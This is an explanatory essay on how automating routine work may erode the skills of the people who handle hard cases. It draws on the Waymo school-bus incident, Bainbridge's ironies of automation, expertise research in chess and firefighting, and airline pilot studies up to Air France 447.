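# Training people to handle the hard cases when AI does the routine work

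## Why people able to handle hard cases may run short

In many occupations, people learn to handle hard cases by first spending years on easy ones. A new radiologist reads thousands of unremarkable scans, and a new lawyer reviews routine contracts. These are apprenticeship tasks, routine work that employers give to beginners and that also teaches them the occupation. AI systems now do much of this work but still pass some cases to people. An exception is a case that the automated system cannot handle, or should not handle alone, and an exception handler is the person who has to resolve it. Many of today's exception handlers learned their trade before AI took over the routine part, and it is less clear how their successors will learn it. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, raised this problem about industrial plants in the early 1980s, and medical educators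 have recently raised it about AI.

Driverless taxis offer a simple example of an exception. At about 7:55 on the morning of January 12, 2026, an empty car belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out, and Texas law requires drivers to stop in that situation. The car sent a remote assistance agent, a person who advises the company's cars from a distance, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. There was no crash. These details come from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US transport-accident investigator, which had not yet determined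 a cause. Waymo had announced a software recall in December 2025 after earlier incidents with school buses. In November 2026 the US road-safety regulator opened a recall query into 2,895 of the company's vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

Waymo described its general requirements for agents in a letter that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published. Applicants need a driving licence and at least five years with a clean record. They attend lectures on the automated system, watch experienced agents at work, practise on playbacks of real events and spend supervised time on the live tools. They must pass a test for each type of request before they handle it, and they recertify every six months.

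That is a fair amount of training, but it also relies on experience the company did not have to provide. Waymo hires people who already drive, so they arrive with years of practice at watching the road, gained by doing the job that the car has taken over. Someone who had ridden in driverless taxis since childhood would start the same course with much less of that experience.

The Austin incident does not show that the agents lack skill, because the video may have arrived late or the agent may have hurried. Five ordinary passenger vehicles also passed the bus that morning, so driving experience does not guarantee good behaviour around a bus. People outside the industry also don't know how often such questions come up. All seven driverless-vehicle companies that answered the senator use remote human helpers, but all refused to disclose how often the helpers step in, according to the Office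 of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

### Where the upper layer learned its work

Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). The cars solve most problems themselves, and the agents respond when a car requests help. A smaller Event Response Team, which Waymo staffs with its most senior and experienced agents, deals with collisions and the police.

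*Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*, by the economist Luis Garicano (2000), explains why firms so often take this shape. Learning to solve problems takes time and effort, and some problems are much rarer than others, so it would be wasteful for everyone to learn everything. Finding out who knows the answer to a question also takes effort. A sensible firm therefore has its production workers learn the common problems and pass the rest up to specialists. Suppose that workers solve a share *p* of their problems themselves, and that each question they pass up takes a specialist a fraction *h* of the time a worker spends on a problem. One specialist can then serve 1/(*h*(1 − *p*)) workers. If *h* is a tenth, that is 100 workers when *p* is 90 percent and 1,000 when *p* is 99 percent. *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, by Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, surveys later applications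 of such models, including to wage inequality, the growth of firms and offshoring.

This arithmetic is somewhat reassuring if an AI system takes over the bottom layer. As the system improves, the firm needs fewer specialists for the same output, so a shortage appears only if the supply of specialists falls faster than the need for them. Waymo told the senator that its cars now send materially fewer requests per mile than before, and that it expects staffing to fall too.

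But in the model people acquire knowledge by paying for it, and it makes no difference whether a specialist ever worked in the layer below. In most real firms the specialist used to be one of the workers. The bottom layer turned out the product, and it also turned out people who could move up. A firm that automates the layer to get the product more cheaply may stop producing the people, and it may not notice for years, because nobody was keeping count of them. (Routine work often paid for the training as well, as when a law firm bills a client for a trainee's hours.)

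### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had already explained, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), why the person at the top might fail when needed. Bainbridge wrote mainly about process plants, where operators run continuous industrial processes from a control room, and took some examples from the flight deck. In the paper, an irony is a combination of circumstances whose result is the opposite of what one would expect.

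The argument begins with a designer who considers the operator unreliable and tries to do without one by automating as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection with little support for any of them. Mostly the operator watches the automatic system, and takes over or calls for help when it goes wrong.

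Taking over requires manual skill. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced operators made it swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills fade without use, especially the finer points of timing, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may now be inexperienced. After taking over, such an operator also has trouble interpreting the instruments, because an odd reading could come from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy adjustment a moment earlier.

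The operator must also diagnose the fault, which is harder to prepare for. People retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and they learn how a process behaves only by using what they know and getting feedback on whether it worked. Later research on expert intuition also stresses the need for such feedback. Classroom teaching without practical exercises is not enough, because learners have no framework for making sense of the lessons and soon forget them. Some of what a good operator knows is what others have called tacit knowledge, which is practical knowledge that nobody can fully write down and that people pick up by doing the work or by working beside someone who has it.

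Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator who has to take over from an automatic system at once must act on very little information. If the process needs a human, something has probably already gone wrong, so the operator will have to take unusual actions. Bainbridge concludes that the operator ought to be more skilled than average and have a lighter workload, but automation has tended to produce the reverse. Calling a supervisor does not solve this, because the supervisor is out of practice too.

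In one sentence, Bainbridge reports "some concern" that the automated systems of the time, monitored by former manual operators, were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators could not be expected to have. The remark is cautious and comes with no data. If it is right, the trouble would arrive late, because a plant could run well for decades with operators who had learned by hand. Its good record over those decades would be weak evidence of how well their successors would perform.

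Researchers had tested less of this than the fame of Bainbridge's paper might suggest. Barry Strauch's *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017) counted about 1,800 scholarly works that had cited it by late 2016, and argued that the problems remained unsolved. Citations are not evidence, but Strauch, who had retired from the NTSB, also points to an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people detected failures better when controlling a system by hand than when monitoring an automatic one. The experiments Bainbridge reviewed had mixed results. In one, people controlled a single loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. In another, pilots facing an emergency planned more with the autopilot on, perhaps because it freed them to think. So automation can help the person in charge during a crisis, though that person may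 no longer know enough to use the help.

Bainbridge's first remedy was to let operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift. This is an early form of reserved practice, which is real work that an organisation leaves to people, though a machine could do it, so that they learn or keep a skill. Bainbridge added that anyone who found the suggestion laughable would have to provide simulators. Simulated practice uses artificial or recorded cases whose outcome affects nobody. A crude simulator is enough to teach the basic behaviour of a process, but training fast and accurate reactions requires the expense of a realistic one.

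The main limit of simulator training is that, as Bainbridge put it, "unknown faults cannot be simulated." Even when engineers can foresee a fault, they may not know how the plant would behave if it has never happened. Trainers can still stage rare events that they know about and the trainee does not, and they can teach general problem-solving strategies. Procedures cannot cover every possibility, and the operator is there to deal with the rest. Bainbridge found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) make the same complaint in *The ironies of 'human factors'*. They trace the habit of teaching people only what a job requires back to the scientific management of the early twentieth century, and argue that systems work in practice because people can vary what they do. Training people only for routine work leaves out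 this ability to adapt, which they need to handle exceptions.

Bainbridge wrote that a system should shut itself down if doing so is simple and inexpensive. A taxi can pull over, which gives people time to work on the problem, and they can be impressive problem solvers when they are free of time pressure. An aircraft in flight doesn't have that option. Bainbridge ended the discussion of training by suggesting that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

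### Losing a skill and never having had it

Bainbridge's operators lost a skill they once had, and the generations after them might never acquire it. Current writers on medicine name these two problems separately. Skill decay, also called deskilling, is the loss of a skill through disuse. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because a machine does the tasks that would have taught it. Tyler Berzin and Eric Topol discuss both in an October 2025 article in *The Lancet*, excerpted in HIFA's *Preserving clinical skills in the age of AI assistance* (2025). Natali (2025) similarly distinguishes deskilling from "upskilling inhibition", which also covers advanced skills that a trainee never gets the chance to develop.

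Colonoscopy offers examples of both losing a skill and never learning it. Grover's *Neverskilling* contrasts experienced doctors with a trainee who has used AI from the first day. The doctors' rate of finding precancerous growths without AI fell from about 28 to about 22 percent after they had worked with it. If AI caused the fall, their skills decayed. The trainee has never worked without AI, so there is no earlier rate to compare. BMJ's *Don't let AI steal your first thought* (2026) compares such a trainee to someone who learns to drive with the autopilot always on and first drives unaided when it switches off.

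Evidence that experienced workers lose skills after they start using AI (decay) is only weak evidence that beginners who train with it fail to develop those skills (never-skilling), though many writers infer one from the other. Researchers can detect decay by testing the same people before and after they start using AI. To detect never-skilling, they need to compare beginners who learned with AI to beginners who learned without it, and then rule out other differences between the groups.

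The mechanisms also differ. A rusty expert has forgotten part of a skill and may recover it with practice, while a beginner still has to build the skill, and AI might hinder or help that. Monnerat's *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education* distinguishes systems that deliver a diagnosis from systems that ask the learner questions and give feedback, and notes that direct causal evidence in clinical trainees is still lacking. Experts might keep their skill through years of working with AI while their successors never acquire it, so evidence that experts have kept their skill does not show that beginners will develop it.

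Cottingham (2026) reports one proposal, from Liu and colleagues, about how never-skilling would happen. Students may never learn to reason because the AI supplies the answer. They may also fail to learn when to trust an output and when to check it, or lose the habit of noticing their own uncertainty. Failing to learn when to check looks especially serious for an exception handler, since much of the job is deciding whether the machine is right.

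That failure is close to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes clinicians who abandoned a correct first judgement after the AI gave them bad advice. People who repeatedly absorb such errors may learn a skill wrongly, which Berzin and Topol call mis-skilling, and this can happen at any stage of a career. The same paper notes that a doctor with twenty years in practice may have hardly ever seen a particular condition, and so is still more or less a beginner at treating it. Never-skilling may therefore affect experienced people too.

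### What to ask about each occupation

Whether the loss of routine work leaves fewer people able to handle hard cases depends on what that work taught and what replaced it. Some of it may have taught very little beyond patience, in which case juniors lose wages but little training. The replacement might be a simulator, a smaller number of real cases, an AI tutor, or nothing. The evidence also depends on what was measured. A study may have tested experts or beginners, with or without the AI, on ordinary cases or on exceptions. Speed on ordinary cases with the AI is weak evidence of how a person would manage an exception alone.

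Waymo's agents learned to read the road through years of driving. The company still requires that experience and adds training through lectures, recorded events and supervised work. It measures agents' correctness and handling time, but its letter gives no figures for either and does not compare agents with a lot of driving experience to those with little.

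## How experts learn to recognise hard cases from ordinary ones

Waymo's agents have years of driving experience, but they don't drive in this job. Psychologists have studied the effects of long experience most closely in chess, where they can measure skill precisely and control what a player sees. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot compared masters with weaker players and found no large difference in how far ahead they searched or how many moves they considered, but the masters thought of better moves. They could also rebuild a position almost perfectly after looking at it for five seconds.

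In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon repeated the memory test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. Each player looked for five seconds at a position of about 25 pieces from the middle of a real game, then tried to set it up from memory. The master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur about 8 and the beginner about 4. When the experimenters arranged the pieces at random, playing strength made no difference, and all three players did worse than the beginner had with real positions.

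So the master did not have a better memory in general. Chase and Simon thought that strong players see familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks, while beginners see mostly single pieces. To find the chunks, they filmed the players and timed the gaps between placing one piece and the next. Pieces placed within two seconds of each other were usually related on the board, for example because one defended the other or because they were side by side and the same colour. Pieces separated by longer pauses were related in these ways about as often as chance would predict. The master's first chunk averaged 3.8 pieces and the beginner's 2.4, and most of the master's chunks were of a few stock types, such as a chain of pawns. Chase and Simon had expected all three players to recall the same number of chunks, but the master also recalled more chunks.

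The study had only three players, and later work corrected one of its findings. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, found that strong players remember somewhat more of a random board than weaker players, probably because even a random board contains a few familiar patterns. Their large advantage on real positions has held up.

In a further test from 1973, the master recognised the actual game behind four of nine positions but recalled those four hardly better than the other five (83 against 79 percent), so remembering a particular game added little to knowing how games generally look. Kahneman and Klein recount in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that Chase and Simon estimated a master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns and needs about ten years of serious play to learn them. They adopt Simon's later definition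 of intuition as recognition, in which something in the situation brings back stored information that contains the answer.

### How fire commanders decide

When the psychologist Gary Klein began studying the officers who command fire crews, he guessed that under time pressure they would compare only two options. They usually considered just one, and many did not feel that they had made a decision. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 officers, who had 23 years of experience on average, about unusual incidents. They identified 156 points at which an officer could have acted differently. At 127 of these, the officer recognised a familiar kind of situation and did what is normally done in it. At 18 the officer weighed options against each other, and at 11 the officer had to invent one.

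They also rarely thought of a particular earlier fire. The researchers found only three such cases. In one, an officer saw a billboard near the roof of a burning apartment building, remembered another billboard that had fallen, and had the crowd moved back. Otherwise, hundreds of house fires seemed to have merged into a general idea of what a house fire is like.

Klein called this way of deciding recognition-primed decision making, and set it out in a chapter of Klein, Orasanu and colleagues (1993), *Decision Making in Action*. One of the incidents, a fire in a four-storey apartment building, shows how it works. The commander saw no smoke at the front, walked round the side, and saw through a basement window that the laundry chute was burning. This matched a familiar type, a fire in a vertical shaft that has only just started. The match brought four things with it:

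- a goal that was within reach, which was to put the fire out before it spread
- something to watch for, namely how far up the chute the fire had climbed
- an expectation that the crews could get above the fire in time
- a usual course of action, which was to send hoses to the first and second floors

The expectation then proved wrong. The crews reported that the fire had already passed the second floor, and the commander, back at the front, saw smoke coming out under the eaves, which does not happen when a fire has only just started. In Klein's model, a failed expectation is evidence that the match was wrong, so the decision maker looks for more information and a better match. The commander now recognised a building that was filling with fire. This match had a different goal and usual action, so the crews stopped fighting the fire and searched the rooms for people, while the commander called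 for a second unit. Everyone got out, but the building burned down.

If there is time, an experienced person also tests an action by imagining it. A team at a forest fire planned to move its crews along a road, but a staff member pictured a slight shift in the wind that would have brought the fire across it, so the team chose a less convenient route. If the imagined action works, the person carries it out. If it almost works, they adjust it, and if it can't be fixed, they try the next most typical action. They take the first option that is good enough rather than looking for the best one.

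Experts also recognise that a seemingly ordinary case is an exception when it breaks their expectations. In another incident, an officer led a crew into a burning house, found what looked like the seat of the fire at the back, and turned a hose on it. The water had less effect than it should have, and the house was getting very hot and very quiet. The officer didn't know why but ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed because the real fire was in the basement. The officer put the decision down to a sixth sense. Klein and colleagues thought the officer knew how heat, noise and water normally go together in a fire, and noticed that this one didn't fit the pattern. If so, the officer could tell from long experience of ordinary fires that this one was different, and did not need to have met a hidden basement fire before.

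Recognition may not be enough to show experts what to do next. One of the incidents was a fire at an oil pumping station that took almost a week to contain and was unlike anything the local firefighters had seen. Officers compared options or invented new ones at 12 of its 22 decision points, compared with 17 of 134 in the other incidents. They mostly did so in groups, and eventually brought in consultants. They also had hours to talk, so unfamiliarity was not the only difference, but the result fits the idea that experts can't rely on recognition when a case resembles nothing they remember.

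These studies are limited because the officers described events from memory, sometimes years later, and the interviewers often had to suggest what the alternatives might have been. The researchers also asked how officers decided but did not judge whether they decided well. In a later comparison reported by Klein and colleagues, expert commanders relied on recognition at 58 percent of difficult decision points and novice commanders at 46 percent, a smaller gap than one might expect. Even cadets in their first ten days of training as tank platoon leaders did so 42 percent of the time. So beginners also match situations to types. Experience may mainly improve the types they match against, which these percentages do not measure.

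### When experience produces skill

Daniel Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree about when to trust intuitive judgement, since Kahneman had spent much of his career studying its failures and Klein its successes. They nevertheless agreed on two conditions. First, the environment must be regular, with noticeable cues that are reliably linked to what happens next. Second, the person needs enough practice to learn those links, with quick and clear feedback. Confidence is a poor guide, because a lucky guesser can feel as sure as an expert. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that such expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions.

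Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions for at least one of their tasks, which is recognising that a baby is developing a life-threatening infection. The environment is regular, since an infection produces early signs, and the nurse soon learns whether the baby was ill. Some nurses can detect an infection before the blood test is positive. Their knowledge was tacit, and at first they could not explain how they did it. Researchers who took them through particular incidents in detail found a range of signs, some of which were missing from the medical literature and a few of which were the opposite of the signs in adults.

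People who forecast political events many years ahead do not meet the conditions. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who followed such experts for years, found they predicted no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the task, because history on that scale is too complex for anyone to forecast. A junior analyst might learn a great deal about a country from routine work, but there is no reason to expect more of it to improve long-range forecasts.

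In most occupations, people are expert at some tasks and poor at others. Researchers have found both real expertise and poor performance among nurses, physicians and auditors. An auditor may be good at checking what customers owe a company and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Suspected fraud is a typical exception in auditing, so this gap is a reason to doubt that routine work prepares people for exceptions.

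The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment kind when feedback is plentiful and accurate, and wicked when it is missing or misleading. Learning Spy's *Is teaching a wicked game* quotes two of his examples. Weather forecasting is kind because forecasters soon find out whether their predictions were right. Emergency physicians may know just as much as forecasters, but their environment is wicked because they have to decide fast and often never hear how the patient got on.

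Misleading feedback can be worse than none. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells the story of a New York physician in the early twentieth century who was famous for diagnosing typhoid before symptoms appeared. The diagnoses always proved right because the physician felt patients' tongues with unwashed hands, which spread the disease. With that feedback, more experience could only have made the physician more confident.

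Hogarth and colleagues define kind and wicked environments more exactly by comparing the cases a person learns from with the cases to which they later apply the lesson. The environment is kind if the two sets match, apart from random error, and wicked if they differ systematically. One of their examples is a manager who hires only people with high test scores and then tries to judge how well the test works. The manager never sees how the rejected applicants would have performed, and hiring more people in the same way does not provide that information.

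An exception handler behind an AI system is in much the same position as that manager, because the handler sees only the cases that the system passes up. The handler never sees the cases that the system wrongly kept, and so has little chance to learn what the system's mistakes look like. The handler also misses the ordinary cases, which gave the officer in the burning house the experience he relied on. A beginner who checks each answer against the AI's answer gets fast and plentiful feedback, but learns to agree with the AI even when it is wrong.

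### Whether volume is what matters

Anders Ericsson, the psychologist people most often cite for the view that expertise is mostly a matter of hours, made a narrower claim. *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer, 1993) reports on violinists at a music academy in West Berlin. By age 18, the best students had practised alone for about 7,400 hours on average, good students for about 5,300, and those training to be music teachers for about 3,400.

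Ericsson attributed the difference to deliberate practice: exercises designed to improve a particular weakness, which the learner repeats with full attention and immediate feedback. Ericsson and colleagues explicitly distinguished this from work, where people are expected to deliver a good result and so rely on methods that already work for them instead of trying what they can't yet do. By that definition, most apprenticeship tasks are not deliberate practice unless a supervisor chooses them to stretch the beginner and corrects the result.

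Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014) challenged the size of the effect of deliberate practice by pooling the results of earlier studies in a meta-analysis, *Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions*. They measured how much of the variance in performance, meaning the differences between people, was associated with differences in practice. At 100 percent, a person's hours of practice would predict their performance exactly. They found 26 percent for games, 21 percent for music, 18 percent for sports, 4 percent for education and less than 1 percent for professions. Practice also explained more of the variance in predictable activities, such as running, than in unpredictable ones, such as handling an aviation emergency.

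Ericsson objected to this measure because many of the pooled studies had counted hours of any kind of practice, including group sessions and activities without a teacher or individual feedback. In *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice on the Acquisition of Expert Performance*, Ericsson and Harwell (2019) kept only the studies that they thought came close to the original definition of deliberate practice. In these studies, practice explained 29 percent of the variance in performance, or 61 percent after a correction for unreliable measurement. Both the choice of studies and the correction are open to dispute. People who practise more may also differ in talent or in how much they enjoy practising, so none of these percentages shows how much a given person would gain from another thousand hours.

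The dispute is mostly about how far talent and other factors limit what good practice can do. Both sides can accept that hours on the job are a poor measure of learning, and this point is more useful for apprenticeship tasks. The figure for professions is weak evidence by itself, partly because it is hard to say what counts as deliberate practice in an office, but it does not support the idea that beginners become experts just by spending time on the job.

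A more direct test is to replace the hours with computer exercises called perceptual learning modules, developed by Philip Kellman, a psychologist of perception. The learner classifies one example after another, often hundreds in a session, and finds out at once whether each answer was right, with very little explanation. The examples vary a lot so that the learner picks up what the members of a category have in common. Training continues until the answers are accurate and fast.

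In *Perceptual Learning Modules in Flight Training* (1994), Kellman and Kaiser trained people to judge what an aircraft was doing from its cockpit instruments. After about an hour, people who had never flown were as accurate as pilots with an average of 1,000 hours in the air, and faster. The pilots then took the same training and, despite their experience, cut their response times by about 60 percent. Krasne, Kellman and colleagues (2013) later reported gains in speed and accuracy among medical students who trained in a similar way on microscope images of tissue.

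The experiment suggests that years of work are a slow way to learn some parts of a job. The hour of training covered only instrument reading, which is a small part of flying, and the test closely resembled the training. At work, cases arrive in no planned order, often with many near-copies of the same one, and the answer may come weeks later or never. A training module can show a rare pattern twenty times in an afternoon. But someone must first collect the cases and label them correctly, so a module cannot include an exception that nobody has seen yet.

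Knowledge that experts cannot at first put into words may also be easier to pass on than it looks. After the interviews with neonatal nurses, researchers confirmed the signs of infection with nurses at another hospital and wrote a course for newcomers. Kahneman and Klein report that the course spread widely, but not whether nurses who took it detected infections earlier.

### What routine work supplies, and what could replace it

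Handling many ordinary cases gives people, among other things, a sense of what is normal. The chess master had this sense, and so did the officer who got the crew out of the burning house. It is probably the most valuable thing that people who will later handle exceptions get from routine work. Selected cases with immediate feedback can teach some of it much faster, especially where the whole case fits on a screen. The selection would have to include many ordinary cases that differ in harmless ways, or the learner will take every oddity for a warning. It seems harder to teach in a module what the officer knew about how heat, noise and the effect of water develop together over several minutes inside a building. Learning that requires real fires or very good simulated practice.

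Routine work also teaches people how often things occur. According to research reviewed in Hogarth's *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?* (2002), people learn these frequencies without trying and can later estimate them fairly well. Hand-picked cases distort these estimates. If half the scans in a training set show disease, the learner may come to expect far more disease than there is in a normal day's scans. A teacher can state the true rate, but people often reason badly with probabilities that they have only been told. Hogarth and colleagues describe a better method, in which people watch a simulated process produce one outcome after another. People who did this gave quite accurate answers to probability problems that people usually get wrong, and felt confident in their answers. This method would be quick and cheap to add to a training course, provided that someone knows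 the real frequencies.

The remaining benefit is fluency. With practice, a task that at first takes conscious effort becomes automatic and frees attention for other things. A fire commander who no longer has to think about where the hoses go can watch the smoke. Modules can make recognition faster, but fluency in a whole job probably requires repeating the whole job. Exception handlers need fluency most when they cannot stop the process while they work out what went wrong, as in an aircraft.

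Plenty of routine work probably teaches beginners very little about hard cases. Copying figures between forms or fixing a document's layout soon becomes fluent, but that fluency is of no use once a machine does the task. Other tasks teach less than they appear to because the feedback is so poor. A loan officer approves many loans, but only a few fail, usually much later, and the officer never finds out whether the rejected applicants would have repaid. Kahneman and Klein thought that algorithms should make these decisions, and a bank that hands them over may lose less expertise than its loan officers' years of service suggest. The routine tasks most worth keeping for beginners are those in which they must commit to a judgement and soon find out whether it was right.

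## Airline pilots and the autopilot

Flying by hand gives this kind of quick feedback, because the instruments show within seconds whether a correction worked. But airline pilots now fly by hand for only a small part of their time in the air on average, usually just during take-off and landing, according to *Flightpath Management* (2022), a set of recommendations from the US Federal Aviation Administration.

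Several systems have taken over the rest, each doing a different part of the job. The autopilot moves the controls, and the autothrottle sets the engine power. The flight director calculates how the aircraft should pitch and bank, and displays the result as a pair of crossbars that a pilot can follow by hand. The flight management computer does most of the navigation. Pilots enter the whole route before departure, and the computer works out distances, times and fuel, tracks the aircraft's position and switches to the next leg at each waypoint. Another system monitors the equipment for failures and suggests remedies. So a pilot who turns off the autopilot but follows the flight director practices moving the controls, while computers still do most of the calculations.

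Autopilots follow fixed rules and are much older than today's AI, so researchers have had decades to study pilots who mostly supervise a machine. A 1971 experiment, which Werfelman (2015) recounts in *Use It or Lose It*, suggested which skills these pilots might lose. The researchers trained pilots in instrument flying until they were proficient, kept them from flying for four months and then tested them. The pilots could still scan the instruments and work the controls surprisingly well, but they had lost much more of mental skills such as remembering procedures, doing arithmetic in their heads and picturing where the aircraft was. US rules still reflect this difference. A pilot can go almost two years without flying and still take off alone under visual rules, but after six months may no longer fly under instrument rules.

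### Taking the automation away in steps

Airline pilots still have work to do when the autopilot is flying, because they are supposed to check what the computers do. In 2014 Stephen Casner, a NASA psychologist, and colleagues published a test of whether this is enough to maintain their skills. Sixteen pilots who flew the Boeing 747-400 for US airlines volunteered for about five hours of tests, mostly in a simulator. They had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average. The researchers chose Memphis as the airport because most of the pilots had never flown there, and supplied a co-pilot who did what the pilot asked but gave no advice.

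To test hand-eye skills, Casner's team compared three levels of help:

- the autopilot, flight director and autothrottle all on
- the pilot working the controls by hand, but following the flight director and with the autothrottle on
- the pilot flying by hand from the basic instruments, without the autopilot or the flight director

The pilots coped well even at the last level. On the final approach, one of the sixteen drifted completely off the radio beam that marks the runway's centreline, and two drifted off the beam that marks the descent path. They noticed quickly and broke off the landing. The pilots had more trouble with speed, especially in the missed approach, the busy manoeuvre of abandoning a landing and climbing away. In one of the two hand-flown conditions, they strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed on 12 of 32 occasions. These are still decent results for people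 who rarely practised. Only two of the sixteen said they at least sometimes turned everything off at work to keep their skills sharp.

The results were worse when the researchers took away the flight management computer and the pilots had to navigate with radio beacons and a chart. Fifteen of the sixteen could tune a beacon and fly to it, so they had not forgotten how to use the equipment. But seven misplaced the missed approach point, where a pilot who cannot see the runway must give up the landing. Six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the approach, and three went below the minimum altitude. Four failed to descend to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart. Only one pilot made no serious errors. The others had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next.

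The researchers then simulated three instrument failures, after secretly disabling the system that would have alerted the pilots to them. In the first two, the pilot's own altimeter or heading indicator was wrong, but others in the cockpit were right. Nearly every pilot said that something seemed wrong, but about a third did not visibly check the other instruments. Twelve pilots followed the faulty altimeter until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude.

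In the third failure, every airspeed reading in the cockpit was wrong. Fifteen of the sixteen pilots followed the false readings until the stall warning went off. (An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift.) Half the pilots set off the warning no more than twice, but the others set it off 4 to 13 times. The seven pilots who said they at least sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular retraining did no better than the rest. The researchers suggest that this training covers a few familiar failures and does not teach pilots to deal with strange readings in general. With so few pilots, though, the researchers could have missed a modest benefit.

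Roughly every two minutes, except during the failures, an experimenter asked pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally or something unrelated. They were thinking about something unrelated 20 percent of the time with full automation, compared with 7 percent when they flew by hand from the basic instruments. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56, where 1 would be a perfect match) and set off more stall warnings when the airspeed reading failed (0.76). There was no such link between mind wandering and errors in hand control.

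Casner's team thought that some pilots use the time the computers free up to follow the flight closely, which maintains their mental skills, while others stop following closely and lose those skills. The correlations fit this explanation but cannot confirm it. A pilot who daydreams in a simulator may always have been less careful. The study also did not measure decline directly, because no one tested these pilots earlier in their careers or tested a group who had kept navigating by beacon. Decline is still the most likely explanation for the navigation results, since all sixteen pilots reported thorough early training with beacons and none had practised with them recently.

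The researchers cautioned that their encouraging result about hand control depends on pilots first mastering the skill, and may no longer hold if flight training puts less emphasis on it.

### How precisely pilots fly by hand

Other researchers are less optimistic about pilots' hand-flying skills. For *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 randomly chosen airline pilots fly an approach by hand from the basic instruments. They grouped the pilots by rank (captain or first officer) and fleet (long-haul or short-haul). Long-haul pilots flew less precisely, and fleet type predicted precision better than any other factor. Recent flying mattered significantly more than total hours or years since flight school.

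In an earlier study, *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers from a major European airline. The captains had about 15,000 hours each and the first officers about 3,400, but in the previous month the captains had averaged 3 landings and the first officers nearly 17. Each pilot came back from a simulated rest break late in the night, had to abandon one approach, and then lost the autopilot and flight director. Seven captains (26 percent) and two first officers (7 percent) strayed further from the ideal path than a licence test allows. The captains' average error was more than twice that of the first officers.

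These captains were also twenty years older than the first officers and flew a much heavier aircraft, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of practice. The four groups in the 2016 study partly solve this problem because they include long-haul first officers and short-haul captains, but they cannot fully separate practice from aircraft type, since long-haul crews generally fly bigger aircraft. Automation is also only part of the reason long-haul pilots get little practice. They make few flights a month, and each flight has only one landing, however long it is.

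The two lines of research disagree less than their summaries suggest. Casner's team counted only large errors, and recorded a pilot as off course only when the needle reached the end of its scale. Haslbeck's teams measured how far the aircraft was from the ideal path throughout the approach, which reveals small losses of precision. A pilot could easily pass Casner's test and do badly on Haslbeck's. Casner's team described some rustiness in hand control but called the skill largely intact because the mental errors were so much worse. Haslbeck's teams had no navigation test to compare hand control with. The choice of pilots may also matter. Casner's pilots were all volunteers, while Haslbeck and colleagues selected theirs at random because they suspected that skilled pilots are more likely to volunteer.

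Together, the studies suggest that pilots who once learned to fly by hand become less precise without recent practice but can usually still control the aircraft. Their ability to work out where the aircraft is, or which instrument is wrong, seems to decline more. Pilots need both skills to handle the hard cases, and they can practise flying by hand for years without practising this kind of diagnosis.

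### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The French accident investigator, BEA, reconstructed the last minutes in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). It was night, the captain had gone to rest, and two co-pilots were flying through tropical storms. At 2:10, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings no longer agreed, and the autopilot and automatic thrust control switched off. The flight computers also changed to a mode without the usual stall protection.

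The original fault lasted about a minute at most. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up sharply, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute while losing speed. The other co-pilot told him to descend, but he did not lower the nose enough. The stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot switched off and sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither co-pilot mentioned it. The aircraft rose to about 38,000 feet, stalled and began to fall with its nose still up. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot switched off and did not recognise the stall either. The aircraft hit the sea less than three minutes later.

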